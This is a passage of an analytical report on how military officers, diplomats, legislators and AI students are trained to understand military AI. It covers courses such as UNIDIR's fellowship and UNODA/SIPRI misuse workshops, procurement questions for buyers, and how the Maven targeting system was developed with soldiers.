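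The longest of these courses reach the fewest people. In 2023 the Army was running its scholars' programme for the second time and its technicians' course for the third. Both belong to the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Their graduates can build or repair a model, which is more than almost any commander needs to do. In early 2026 the Army opened a career field for AI and machine-learning officers. This helps the Army use their training, which a course alone can't ensure. Without a career field, a captain with a new master's degree in AI may go straight back to an ordinary staff job.

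West Point has a programme on AI for all cadets, including future infantry and artillery officers who would not have picked computer science. A cadet who graduates at 22 will usually be close to 40 before she commands a battalion, and the models she studied will be long out of use. She will still be able to use ideas such as distribution shift and the arithmetic of rare targets, if her instructors taught them. Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment with future officers at West Point.

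Arizona State University helped the Army build a module on AI for warrant officers. Warrant officers are a sensible group to start with because they stay in one technical field for most of their careers, while other officers change jobs every two or three years. Cruickshank describes an exercise from the advanced course at the Army's intelligence school. Students must find a problem in their own work that AI might solve and plan how they would introduce the solution. They also learn what a failing system looks like.

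The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has taught officers at several levels. Generals, admirals and senior civilians can take a course of a few days that requires no technical background, and some naval officers earn a certificate in applied AI alongside a master's degree. The Air Force pilot program was MIT's largest attempt to find out what such students want, using questionnaires and interviews with the 230 participants. Students liked practical exercises and lessons they could fit around their work, and wanted more examples from their own jobs. These findings can help course designers, but they measure satisfaction, and the pilot program did not test whether participants later bought better software or caught more false alarms.

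### Learning to use a tool and learning to judge it

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, and offered free training with it. More than a million people had used the portal by February 2026. It launched with Google's Gemini, and Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal has probably exposed more American officers to an AI system than all the courses above.

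Teaching officers to use a chatbot is fairly easy. In a morning, they can learn to phrase a request, attach a document and ask for a shorter answer, which lets them summarise a forty-page order in a few minutes. But they may still be unable to tell whether the summary omitted an important detail, such as a bridge being unable to carry tanks.

To teach judgement, the instructor could hand out 20 summaries with the original orders and ask students to find the five that omit something important. Afterwards they would discuss which omissions were easy to miss and whether a staff under time pressure should use such summaries at all. This takes longer, and the instructor has to prepare new material whenever the model changes. The instructor would also measure success by the number of omissions found rather than by minutes saved, as in the first course.

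Officers with three chatbots on one portal also need to learn that the chatbots are not independent sources, because the models were trained on much of the same text. Otherwise, officers may ask all three and trust an answer because the chatbots agree.

Officers need some skill with a tool to judge it. Those who have never used a chatbot know about its errors only from other people's accounts, and may avoid it for tasks it could do safely and quickly. The free training therefore has some value, but departments risk counting it as AI literacy and teaching nothing more.

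Courses for leaders can also bias officers toward using AI. Cruickshank wants them to teach officers to spot problems that AI could solve, and the warrant officers do this in their exercise. He warns that AI is no "catch-all", but an officer assigned to find a use for AI will generally find one. An instructor could balance the exercise by also asking each student for a problem where AI looks attractive but the student would advise the commander against it.

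### Britain, NATO and beyond

Britain sets more demanding written requirements for what its people should understand about AI than the American declaration on responsible military use does. One of the five ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022 requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. It also requires designers to build in ways to make that understanding possible, so a confusing display would breach the principle even if the operator had passed every course. The ministry turned the principles into a directive in November 2024. Two months later, the House of Commons Defence Committee said a gap remained between the ministry's ambitions for AI and its actual skills and equipment.

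NATO members share principles for the responsible use of AI, but each trains its own officers. In 2023 the alliance began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which covers AI projects but not the people who use the resulting systems. NATO's operational command bought a version of Maven in 2025, so officers from many countries may now read the same recommendations after quite different training. A course on Maven, including its error figures for each kind of terrain, would be a good place for the alliance to start, because it would not require 32 governments to agree on a general syllabus.

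The best-documented Chinese programme trains engineers. In 2018 the Beijing Institute of Technology, a university with close ties to the arms industry, chose 31 school-leavers from more than 5,000 candidates for a four-year course in intelligent weapons. China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, also has a college of intelligence science. Outsiders know little about what Chinese officers such as infantry colonels learn about automation bias. This matters to them because a rival's officers may have to decide whether to believe a false alarm.

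India's army has set up an AI centre at the college that trains its signals officers. Kenya's armed forces held a basic AI course in 2026. Like most countries, Kenya buys its advanced weapons abroad, so its officers have less use for programming lessons than for learning what a buyer should ask, such as whether the supplier tested the system in terrain like northern Kenya's. They have to ask before the purchase, because a state that depends on foreign suppliers can't easily repair the software later.

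### Examinations for operators and certificates for units

Most of these courses end with a certificate of completion. Armed forces are stricter about other dangerous equipment. Military pilots fly regular check flights with an examiner, and tank crews must pass a gunnery test together before their commander counts them as ready. In 2025 researchers at CSET proposed similar requirements for AI decision-support systems. Operators would have to pass an examination before using a system, and their unit would have to earn a certificate and renew it periodically. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer to monitor how people use the systems and record what goes wrong.

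The value of an examination depends on its questions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might well have passed an examination on generic missiles, so a useful one would have had to include many false alarms.

They also have to mark the answers in a way that catches both candidates who trust the detector too much and those who trust it too little. Suppose an operator sees 50 alarms from the launcher detector, of which ten are correct, roughly the share in the earlier example. A candidate who rejects all 50 misses every launcher but still scores 80 per cent, while one who accepts all 50 scores 20 per cent. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, the examiners would pass the officer who ignores the machine. If they made half the alarms correct to avoid this, candidates would learn to expect far more real launchers than they will meet in the field. It is better to keep the realistic mix and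 set two pass marks, such as accepting at least eight of the ten correct alarms and rejecting at least 32 of the 40 false ones. The first would catch algorithm aversion and the second automation bias.

Certifying the unit as well as the operator covers mistakes made as information passes between people. An analyst may correctly mark an alarm as doubtful, but a colleague may then copy the coordinates into a list of targets without noting the doubt. The analysts' 2019 note about the school in Minab reportedly got lost in a similar way. An examiner could plant an outdated record in an exercise and see whether anyone catches it before the simulated strike.

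Renewal matters more for AI than for tanks because AI systems change more often. If a supplier issues a new model every three months and the army installs each one, a crew that passes in January will have worked with four models by the following January, so a yearly test would be too infrequent. An army could instead require a short new examination after any update that changes the error rates by more than an agreed amount. This again depends on having testers who measure those rates.

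No armed force has announced that it requires all three of CSET's measures. The closest steps concern the responsible AI officer, but the appointments are far above unit level. Someone who answers for a whole service can write guidance, but can't notice that one battalion's night shift has stopped checking alarms. Under Britain's 2024 directive, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. In the United States, the military services and defence agencies have each designated or hired somebody to lead on responsible AI, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*.

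Cost is an obvious reason for the delay. The US Army alone has hundreds of battalions, and a responsible AI officer in each would need training, time and enough rank to contradict the operations staff. A commander could give the job to an existing officer as an extra duty, as units already do with safety. That would be much cheaper, but the officer would have to record mistakes made by the people who write her performance reports.

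### Speed first in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to make the Pentagon an "AI first" fighting force. It set new deadlines for developing AI and required commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It also required the department to measure how new systems affect its missions. The strategy called for models without usage rules that might limit lawful military applications, the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

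The 30-day target makes some kinds of training nearly useless. A course on a particular model that takes three months to write would be finished after the model's replacement had arrived. Instructors can still teach methods that stay useful when the model changes, such as repeating a question, checking the answer against the original document or asking what share of the test pictures showed a target. Operators of targeting systems also need current error figures, and 30 days gives testers little time to produce them for desert, forest and snow and pass them on.

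GAO notes that the Pentagon's 2022 plan presents responsible AI partly as a way to speed up adoption by building trust and overcoming hesitation. That aim is fair when officers reject good software, but it is a poor guide to training officers who already trust the software too much, as some Central Command staff reportedly did before Minab.

The office in charge of the 2022 plan had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of GAO's findings, adds that officials thought it unlikely they would fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council through which the services share problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told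 GAO that the council could have helped with difficulties they had in those months. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished.

Bot Mutiny reports two complaints relevant to teaching from GAO's survey of ten military organisations. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, where much targeting work takes place. The Air Force said that suppliers did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models. An Air Force officer could therefore learn which questions to ask about a model and still not get answers.

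GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out its earlier advice, including on identifying the AI workforce. These findings cover posts, meetings and paperwork rather than what officers know, and filling the ten posts would not guarantee better-informed officers. But the CDAO is also responsible for AI training services across the department, and an office with these problems will struggle to keep courses up to date when a new model appears every few months.

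### Fewer places at universities

Hegseth also changed where senior officers study. In February 2026 he cancelled fellowships for them at a number of well-known universities, which he accused of "woke indoctrination". The order, the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), takes effect in the academic year 2026–27 and lets current students finish. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

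The cuts affected 93 officers at 22 institutions, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Harvard lost 21 fellowships, MIT seven and Carnegie Mellon five. MIT and Carnegie Mellon also teach AI to the armed forces, and together they had about one in eight of the lost places. Fellows did research and took graduate classes, not necessarily in AI, but those at MIT and Carnegie Mellon lost a year of easy access to people who build it.

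It is less clear how far the break goes. In a video, Hegseth spoke of cancelling "all Department of War attendance" at MIT and other universities, but the memo's list covers only the senior fellowships. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported in *Pentagon to cut senior officer fellowship programs at MIT, other top schools* (2026) that undergraduate officer training appeared to be unaffected. Ma (2026) noted in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* that the Army's AI centre is at Carnegie Mellon, and that the centre did not immediately answer when asked about its future.

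The Pentagon has since picked replacements, including Virginia Tech and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (The College Fix, *Department of War taps Virginia Tech, UNC Chapel Hill*, 2026). Virginia Tech is a large engineering university, so officers who want to learn about AI will find teachers there. If the new fellowships steer officers away from technical departments, that would do more harm than the change of universities itself.

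A larger reform followed on 9 November, when Hegseth issued 33 directives for the staff and war colleges. He complained of "academic drift" and wanted them to focus more on fighting and winning wars. *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (Parry, 2026) reports that courses will end with a standard wargame or a comprehensive examination, and that the colleges will create teaching posts for officers who have recently held operational commands. Hegseth also intends to cut civilians from the colleges, according to *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (Fletcher, 2026).

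The reform could improve or weaken what officers learn about AI. A compulsory wargame tests judgement better than an essay does if its designers include a decision-support system that is reliable in one phase and wrong in the next. Officers who have just commanded units that used Maven could describe how its errors appear in operations. But the civilians at these colleges include scholars who study technology and officials from other departments who attend as students. With fewer of them, officers would have less contact with two of the groups whose knowledge they lack.

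The Pentagon has been adding AI to the training of particular groups. In November it made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training for cybersecurity staff, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported in December that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on baseline requirements, which a senior training official called "very basic". The department was still deciding on this minimum six years after the strategy that committed it to teaching the whole workforce about AI.

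## How have diplomats and AI specialists been taught each other's subject?

UN bodies and research institutes offer diplomats and AI specialists short voluntary courses on each other's subject, mostly lasting between two days and two weeks. Governments pay for many of them. Armed forces can order officers to take a course, but nobody can order a doctoral student in robotics to learn the law of war, and a diplomat who covers five other subjects may never have a free week to study AI.

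Policymakers are expected to learn about AI, but technical experts are not always asked to engage with policy, according to a UN webinar summarised in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026).

### Words with two meanings

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, held a webinar on 7 May 2026 with South Korea's support. More than 160 people from diplomacy, technology, universities and civil society heard three researchers explain why technical and policy people misunderstand each other even when they use the same words.

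"Accuracy" was one example. In the AI literature, it means the share of correct answers on a particular test set. In the talks on autonomous weapons, "predictability" matters more. It means being able to anticipate how a weapon will behave in all the circumstances an army expects to use it in. A delegate who confuses the two might take a score of 94 per cent on desert footage as evidence that a system will behave predictably over snow.

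The speakers also distinguished between three terms. Transparency is about what is in the whole system, how its makers built it and how it behaves. Explainability means being able to understand why the system gave a particular answer, which the speakers called an unsolved problem for neural networks. Traceability means being able to work back through the data, design and training. A delegate who knows this can see that a clause requiring every targeting system to be "explainable" would either rule out neural networks or mean very little. Engineers could, however, comply with a clause on keeping records.

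Other misunderstandings are about responsibility. One speaker argued that companies add caveats to their test results that leave the armed forces responsible for how the technology is used, while policymakers may assume that the engineers have already dealt with the legal questions. If press reports are right, Central Command and Palantir had much the same misunderstanding before the strike on Minab.

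A short session can also teach an overstated claim. Richard records the warning that neural networks do not generalise beyond their training data. Taken literally, this is wrong, since any useful detector works on pictures it was not trained on, as TNO's model did with two of its Ukrainian videos. It would be safer to teach delegates that a test result may not hold under new conditions.

UNODA reported the attendance and the arguments, but not whether delegates used the words differently at the UN's informal exchanges in Geneva five weeks later.

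### A week in Geneva for 33 diplomats

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR (2026), runs a longer course, the Women in AI Fellowship. From 8 to 12 June 2026, 33 women diplomats from 32 countries and one regional organisation attended it at the UN's Geneva office. Lecturers explained how AI works and where its biases come from, how armed forces use it, how the law of war applies to it and which negotiations deal with it. The fellows also took part in tabletop exercises on governing military AI and daily small-group discussions, and met military personnel, company representatives and the head of UNODA.

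The timing was useful because fellows could attend the UN exchanges the following Monday with the law and the vocabulary fresh in their minds. The visit to the particle physics laboratory CERN on the last day is harder to justify. UNIDIR presented CERN as a scientific organisation born of international cooperation, but CERN's members publish their results, while states negotiating over military AI want to keep their software secret.

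Twelve countries, including Canada, Germany, South Korea and Switzerland, paid for the fellowship together with Microsoft. The United States, China and Russia were not among the donors.

More than 200 people from 100 countries applied for the week in Geneva, and roughly one in six got a place. UNIDIR reported "overwhelmingly positive feedback", but people who had competed that hard to attend would probably enjoy it, so their approval is weak evidence of what they learned. With so many applicants, UNIDIR could fill some of the places by lot from equally qualified candidates, then compare what those who attended and those who didn't do in later negotiations.

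New diplomats in Geneva can also take the Disarmament Orientation Course, which UNIDIR and UNODA hold every year. UNIDIR reported that 47 participants from national governments and regional organisations attended in September 2025. The two-week course has six modules, on subjects such as outer space, biological weapons and ammunition. Military AI shared the closing session with cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. This breadth suits a diplomat from a small mission who covers all of disarmament alongside other subjects. She will learn where states discuss military AI and whom to call, but she won't have time to practise reading a test report. UNIDIR described the course's content and attendance but gave no results from any test of the participants.

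Both courses are small compared with the number of people who need them. If the fellowship took diplomats from 32 new countries each year, reaching all 193 UN members would take seven years. Diplomats commonly change posts every three or four years, so by then most of the first fellows would be working on something else.

A permanent institution could cope better with this turnover. On 17 June 2026, the last day of the exchanges in Geneva, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. According to UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), the centre combines research, dialogue and practical support, including training, and aims to make it easier for developing countries to take part. It also plans to write a lexicon of AI and security, which might reduce the confusion over "accuracy" and "predictability". The centre is too new to have results.

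### Courses that mix the professions

The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI have designed a course for several professions. Its second edition took place on 21 and 22 May 2026. SIPRI announced sessions on autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, on the law of war and accountability, and on how ideas such as predictability and traceability affect legal debates. The organisers invited senior policymakers, legal advisers, officers, diplomats, technologists and staff of international courts. The Asser Institute's earlier description, *Governance of AI-driven military technologies and International Law*, named policymakers, lawyers and diplomats but not technologists.

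When lawyers and engineers learn together, a lawyer who says that a system must be predictable can ask an engineer how to test that, but only if engineers attend. Those who finish receive a professional certificate from the two institutes, which may be more useful to a legal adviser than to someone who writes software. The organisers announced an intended audience but gave no attendance figures or measure of what participants learned.

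UNODA's webinars are open to everyone, but they too seem to attract few people from industry. In March 2025 South Korea paid for two, which drew 205 and 187 people. Half came from governments, 30 per cent from civil society and 20 per cent from international and regional organisations, according to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*. Those shares total 100 per cent, which leaves almost no room for companies. Another 33 delegates met in person that July.

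UNODA's *Second MAPS Dialogue on Capacity Building and International Cooperation on AI* (2025) recounts the second webinar, where speakers described different needs. Major Jamal Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry wanted AI training designed for military staff that combines technical skill with ethics, and ways to retain the people trained. Valeria Chiappini Koscina said that Chile's ministries struggle to work together on AI and that the country's legislation excludes military AI. Sumaya Nur Adan, who spoke for civil society, pointed to shortages of computing power, evaluation tools and local data.

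A course can meet only the first of these needs. A Chilean diplomat might come home from the fellowship knowing what to ask about a targeting system, only to find that the office buying it never consults her ministry. A Kenyan tester who has learned about distribution shift still needs local footage and a computer to measure it. Chiappini thought that breaking down barriers between ministries was part of capacity-building. That is a reason to invite a diplomat, a procurement official and an officer from the same country together, though they would take up three places instead of one.

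A briefing can also prepare diplomats for a particular negotiation. UNODA held two for states in Asia and the Pacific before the General Assembly's disarmament committee met in October 2025. They explained the resolutions on military AI that delegates would soon discuss, according to *Regional Briefings on Information and Communications Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, from UNODA's regional centre, UNRCPD. Delegates could use what they learned within weeks, but a briefing on resolutions teaches them little about how a detector fails.

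### Legislators and their staff

Legislators mostly rely on staff who follow many subjects. In 2022 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI began inviting US congressional staff from both parties to a three-day boot camp on its campus. The camp covers AI in general, with national security as one of several subjects, and takes a few dozen people at a time. Congress has 535 voting members, so each session reaches fewer than one office in ten.

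Any benefit should show up in the text of bills. For example, a staff member who has done the arithmetic on detecting rare targets would not write a law that simply requires 95 per cent accuracy.

In 2022, Congress also required the White House budget office to provide an AI course for officials who buy for federal agencies. Four years later, officials still told GAO that they had too little access to data scientists and engineers, a shortage that a course can't fix.

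### Five questions before signing a contract

Argüello (2026) argues in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* that a small group of states and companies controls advanced military AI, and that most governments will never develop it but will buy it, license it or depend on it. A ministry may believe it has acquired a capability when it is "importing dependency" on a foreign supplier. Argüello, who founded the NPSGLOBAL Foundation and has a background in nuclear non-proliferation, made this case at the Geneva exchanges on 16 June.

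She thinks workshops are useful only if they enable a state to do something it could not do before. She lists nine such abilities, from sharing basic terms and understanding the law to investigating accidents and retiring a system safely. She considers the gaps in how states acquire AI the most urgent, so she proposes five questions that a government should be able to answer before it signs a contract. The examples apply these questions to the imagined aid that searches drone video for rocket launchers.

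| Question for the buyer | What could go wrong with the targeting aid |
|---|---|
| Who controls updates and remote access? | The supplier installs a new model overnight, and the error rates that the army measured no longer apply |
| Which foreign laws and orders bind the supplier? | The supplier's government stops exports during a war, so nobody retrains the aid when the enemy repaints its vehicles |
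| Can the state test, audit and explain the system? | The contract gives the army no logs, so it can't find out why the aid marked a tractor |
| What happens after an accident or misuse? | Army and supplier each expect the other to investigate, and the aid stays in use |
| Can the state leave without losing the capability? | The army's labelled footage is in a format that only this supplier's software can read |

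None of the questions requires much knowledge of machine learning. A procurement official could learn them in a morning and practise on real contracts that afternoon. GAO's audit gives some support for this emphasis, although it concerns the richest buyer in the world. The officials who had struggled with the early Maven contracts wanted more training on contract clauses, not on AI.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the question about foreign orders is realistic. A foreign army that depended on Anthropic would have had no say when President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to drop the company.

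Argüello's five questions don't cover how well the product performs. A ministry could get good answers to all of them and still buy a detector whose alarms are right 9 per cent of the time, because a right to test is of little use to people who don't know what to test for. They also don't cover whether AI suits the task at all, which several speakers at UNODA's 2026 webinar wanted states to decide first. A course built on Argüello's list would also need an hour on false alarms.

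A small country may also know what to ask a supplier but lack the bargaining power to get answers. If it wants only fifty licences, the supplier can offer its standard contract and wait for the country to accept. Argüello proposes that states share model clauses and checklists for assessing suppliers. Although she does not spell this out, sharing clauses could give small countries more bargaining power. If twenty of them demanded the same audit clause, a supplier would risk losing twenty customers by refusing, and would have to negotiate the wording only once if it agreed.

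Argüello's most contentious proposal is that international cooperation should first build a state's ability to evaluate and supervise AI, and only then help it obtain sensitive systems. A country under attack will not want to wait, and governments that have heard similar conditions attached to nuclear technology may suspect that rich states are again deciding who is ready. Argüello insists that the help must be non-discriminatory, but she does not say who would judge when a state has learned enough. She also gives no example of trained buyers getting a better contract, so her argument rests on reasoning and on practice in other fields.

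States with nuclear plants use peer review to have foreign experts examine their safety procedures without handing over secrets. Ministries could examine each other's purchasing rules in the same way. Officials from two countries that use the same supplier would have plenty to compare.

### Two days for future AI specialists

The best-documented attempt to teach AI specialists about security is a project that UNODA and SIPRI began in early 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) set aside almost €1.8 million over three years for the project's research, workshops and other events. Much of the work was for students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), because they could learn to think about risks before their habits were fixed.

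UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes four workshops. The first took place in Malmö in November 2023 with 24 students from 17 countries, the second in Tallinn in February 2024 with 18 students from 13 countries, and the third in Lisbon that June with 18 students from 11 countries. The fourth was planned for Brussels in November 2024. The first three reached 60 people, a tiny share of the world's AI students.

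The organisers looked for master's and doctoral students in AI, robotics and related fields, and chose them for motivation and diversity. The project covered travel and accommodation for those who came from elsewhere. Applicants to the Brussels workshop needed no knowledge of ethics or security, and the workshop had no homework. They had to be at a university in Europe, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, Asia or Oceania, so students at US universities, where several leading AI companies recruit, could not apply. In May 2025 the project held a two-day meeting in New York, where researchers, teachers and students discussed how to bring these risks into STEM courses and met UN officials.

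At each two-day workshop, students attended seminars on responsible AI, the misuse of civilian technology and international rules, and answered live polls. They then took part in red- and blue-teaming exercises and wrote their own risk assessments. Red teaming comes from cybersecurity, where a friendly red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

An exercise of this kind might use the example of a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones, which comes from *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025). In a scenario invented here around that example, a university laboratory has written the algorithm so that thirty drones can search a forest for lost hikers, and it wants to publish the code on GitHub.

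1. The red team lists who might misuse the code and what else they would need. An armed group could buy cheap drones, attach explosives and replace the hikers with soldiers as the thing to search for.
2. The blue team proposes safeguards. The laboratory could publish the method without the code, release a version that controls only five drones, or give the full version to rescue services it has checked.
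3. The red team attacks these safeguards. A good programmer could rebuild the code from the article, and anyone who understands the five-drone version might remove its limit.
4. The blue team revises its plan, perhaps by leaving one important detail out of the article, and asks the university's review board for advice.
5. Both teams estimate how likely the remaining misuse is and how much harm it would do. They weigh this against the lives that rescuers might save, and decide what to publish.

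The fourth step matters because reviewers and other researchers need details to check a result. Boulanin and colleagues list similar safeguards and want academics to look for a balance between publishing everything and nothing.

Many doctoral students at the workshops said it took a good deal of imagination to see how their theoretical work could cause harm, a difficulty that this kind of practice addresses. A real case can help, such as one that Charles Ovink, the UNODA official who worked on the project, describes in ORF's *AI risks for international peace and security*. In 2022, researchers who used a model to keep toxic substances out of new medicines reversed its purpose, and it suggested 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. When they published the experiment as a warning, they described its general logic but withheld the details.

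UNODA published the number of students, their countries and the types of exercise, but no comparison of what the students could do before and after the training. In *Attended an educational workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*, one participant, Negishi, listed what he had learned in Malmö, including how AI can endanger peace and how to reduce the danger, which shows that he remembered what was taught. The EU based its own evaluation on quarterly reports from UNODA and SIPRI, the organisations that ran the project.

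The organisers could easily have tested what the students learned by giving them a new research abstract on the first morning and another on the second afternoon, then counting how many plausible misuses and workable safeguards the students found each time. A year later, they could have asked whether any of the students had consulted a review board or changed a publication.

### From workshops to a handbook

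On 31 July 2025 UNODA published the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, written by three people from the project (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025). It is meant to help people who build AI understand, evaluate and reduce the risk that others will misuse civilian technology, and it explains how decisions during research and publication affect that risk. Teachers can use parts of it in their courses and individuals can read it on their own, so it can reach far more people than a workshop. The project's teaching material has units on AI and peace, on how governments regulate technology, and on standards and tools for responsible innovation.

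Whether students see the handbook depends on their professors, who have several reasons to leave it out. In some countries a government body sets the curriculum, and elsewhere the timetable is already full. Universities promote researchers for publications and give no credit for assessing misuse. Large universities often have a board that can advise on risky work, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves, and junior ones often don't.

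Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn University of Technology as exceptions that have tried to make ethics and responsible innovation a normal part of technical education. Three of the four universities also helped with the project's events, so the project's contacts may have influenced the list. The researchers judge that STEM students' understanding of security risks remains "superficial and uneven", based on workshops and interviews that they describe as anecdotal evidence. They did not survey courses around the world.

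The project also held four roundtables to win over professors and other faculty members. The one in Brussels lasted two hours, according to FARI's *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners*. Two hours is enough to exchange examples, but a professor who wants to add a class on misuse also needs her department's permission to drop something else.

### Misuse by others and sales to an army

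The EU wanted the project to address "diversion and misuse" of civilian AI by irresponsible actors. The workshops teach a student much more about how to keep her drone algorithm away from terrorists than about what to do if a defence ministry offers to buy it.

Some of the skills carry over. A student used to asking who might use her work, and how, will find it easier to imagine a tired officer using it on a night shift. Software that keeps a drone out of certain areas helps against both deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. But the red team looks for malicious users, and a crew that misreads a score of 0.8 means no harm. The engineer who builds the targeting aid has to know why its default label should be "unknown", what the testers will need from her and which facts a military lawyer will ask for. A course on the law of war that uses software as its example would teach her this.

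The EU had political reasons for focusing the project on civilian AI. The Council's decision bars the project from setting new standards or entering areas that belong to the member states, as defence largely does. The project also filled a gap, because diplomats had spent years on autonomous weapons and paid little attention to civilian AI.

Boulanin and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts. A student who attended the Malmö workshop in 2023 expecting a civilian career may now work for a military supplier without having changed jobs. Smaller companies told the project that they rarely treated dual use as a priority and felt less able than large companies to address it. An army that buys from one of these smaller companies may be the first to discuss the law of war with the company's engineers.

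Some American universities approach the subject from the military side. In Hacking for Defense, which began at Stanford in 2016, student teams spend a term on a problem from a military or intelligence organisation. They interview dozens of people who face the problem, and often discover that their first idea would not have helped. The designers of Aegis and Maven needed this contact with users. But the course doesn't teach students to ask whether a rival could misread their product, and because it is built around solving the customer's problem, it gives them little reason to advise against a solution.

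### Older models from nuclear policy

Teachers faced the same difficulty decades earlier with nuclear weapons, because physicists knew little about strategy and diplomats knew little about physics. Italian physicists founded the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts in 1966 to bring scientists and other scholars together for courses lasting a week or more. Since 2003, the University of California has run a summer boot camp on nuclear policy for graduate students in the natural and social sciences. Physicists at these courses study deterrence alongside political scientists, whereas the Malmö workshop was for technical students.

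The UN's disarmament fellowship, which dates from 1979, takes about 25 young officials a year through several weeks of lectures and visits to negotiations and treaty bodies. Some former fellows have gone on to lead their countries' delegations. The fellowship may have helped them, but governments probably nominated people who were already doing well.

The training of nuclear inspectors offers the most useful lesson for AI. New inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency learn to measure real uranium and plutonium at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The instructors know what is in each container, so they can tell at once whether a trainee has measured correctly. In a similar course for diplomats, an instructor could hand out a draft clause and the test results of three AI detectors, and ask which ones comply. If it only requires a system to be "reliable", the diplomats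 will give different answers, and they can then rewrite the clause.

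## What happens when the groups work, negotiate or rehearse together?

Officers, officials and AI specialists can also learn from each other without a course, by working on the same problem. The Maven Smart System, the targeting software that US forces used against Iran in 2026, grew out of several years of such joint work.

### How soldiers and programmers built Maven

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, traces the system to two colonels. The Pentagon set up its AI project in 2017 under Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, and the Army at first assigned an intelligence brigade to it. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with the units that fire weapons. He found a partner in Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises abroad at short notice.

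The corps developed its version of Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Development ran in 90-day cycles. O'Callaghan gave the software companies goals instead of fixed requirements, and sometimes two or more companies worked on the same task. Soldiers then used the software to find possible targets, filter out unlawful ones, rank the rest, assign them to a unit and fire. They started with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

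Company engineers sat beside the soldiers during the exercises, taught them the system and noted which features were useful and which were frustrating. Some engineers also went abroad with the corps.

Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was becoming less accurate as the weather changed. It still worked, but they told the developers, who quickly improved it for different kinds of weather. Operators also learned to switch algorithms off when accuracy dropped. At the start, some soldiers had dismissed the software altogether. If Probasco's interviewees are right, the corps moved from algorithm aversion towards calibrated trust because soldiers saw the system become less accurate in conditions they could recognise.

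The method requires people who understand operations, AI and government contracting, as Cukor and O'Callaghan both did, and few officers know all three. It also requires companies that can afford to take part. At least 21 did, some at a loss or before they had a contract, which a small start-up could not do for long.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the project, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. People who are proud of a project can describe how it worked more reliably than they can judge how well it worked. The corps's own deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

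### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known result is that roughly 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq with the support of more than 2,000 staff. This is good evidence that software can remove much of the clerical work, since without Maven staff collect images, request permission, choose munitions and pass on orders largely by hand.

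But the two headcounts cover different roles. The 2,000 include support staff, while the 20 leave out the engineers at those companies and the agencies that supply the images. The corps was also not fighting a war of its own when it matched the Iraq cell, so its sensors didn't face deception on the scale that Ukraine's drones now do.

The comparison measures efficiency but not mistakes. If a cell gets 2 per cent of its targets wrong, it makes two mistakes a day at 100 targets and 20 at 1,000, even with equally accurate software. Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to read a label but rarely enough to find out how old the label is, which mattered at the school in Minab.

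The comparison also cannot show how much the soldiers' contact with engineers contributed, because satellites, networks and computers all improved after 2003. To isolate the effect of the exercises, the Army would have had to give the same software to a second corps that never met the developers.

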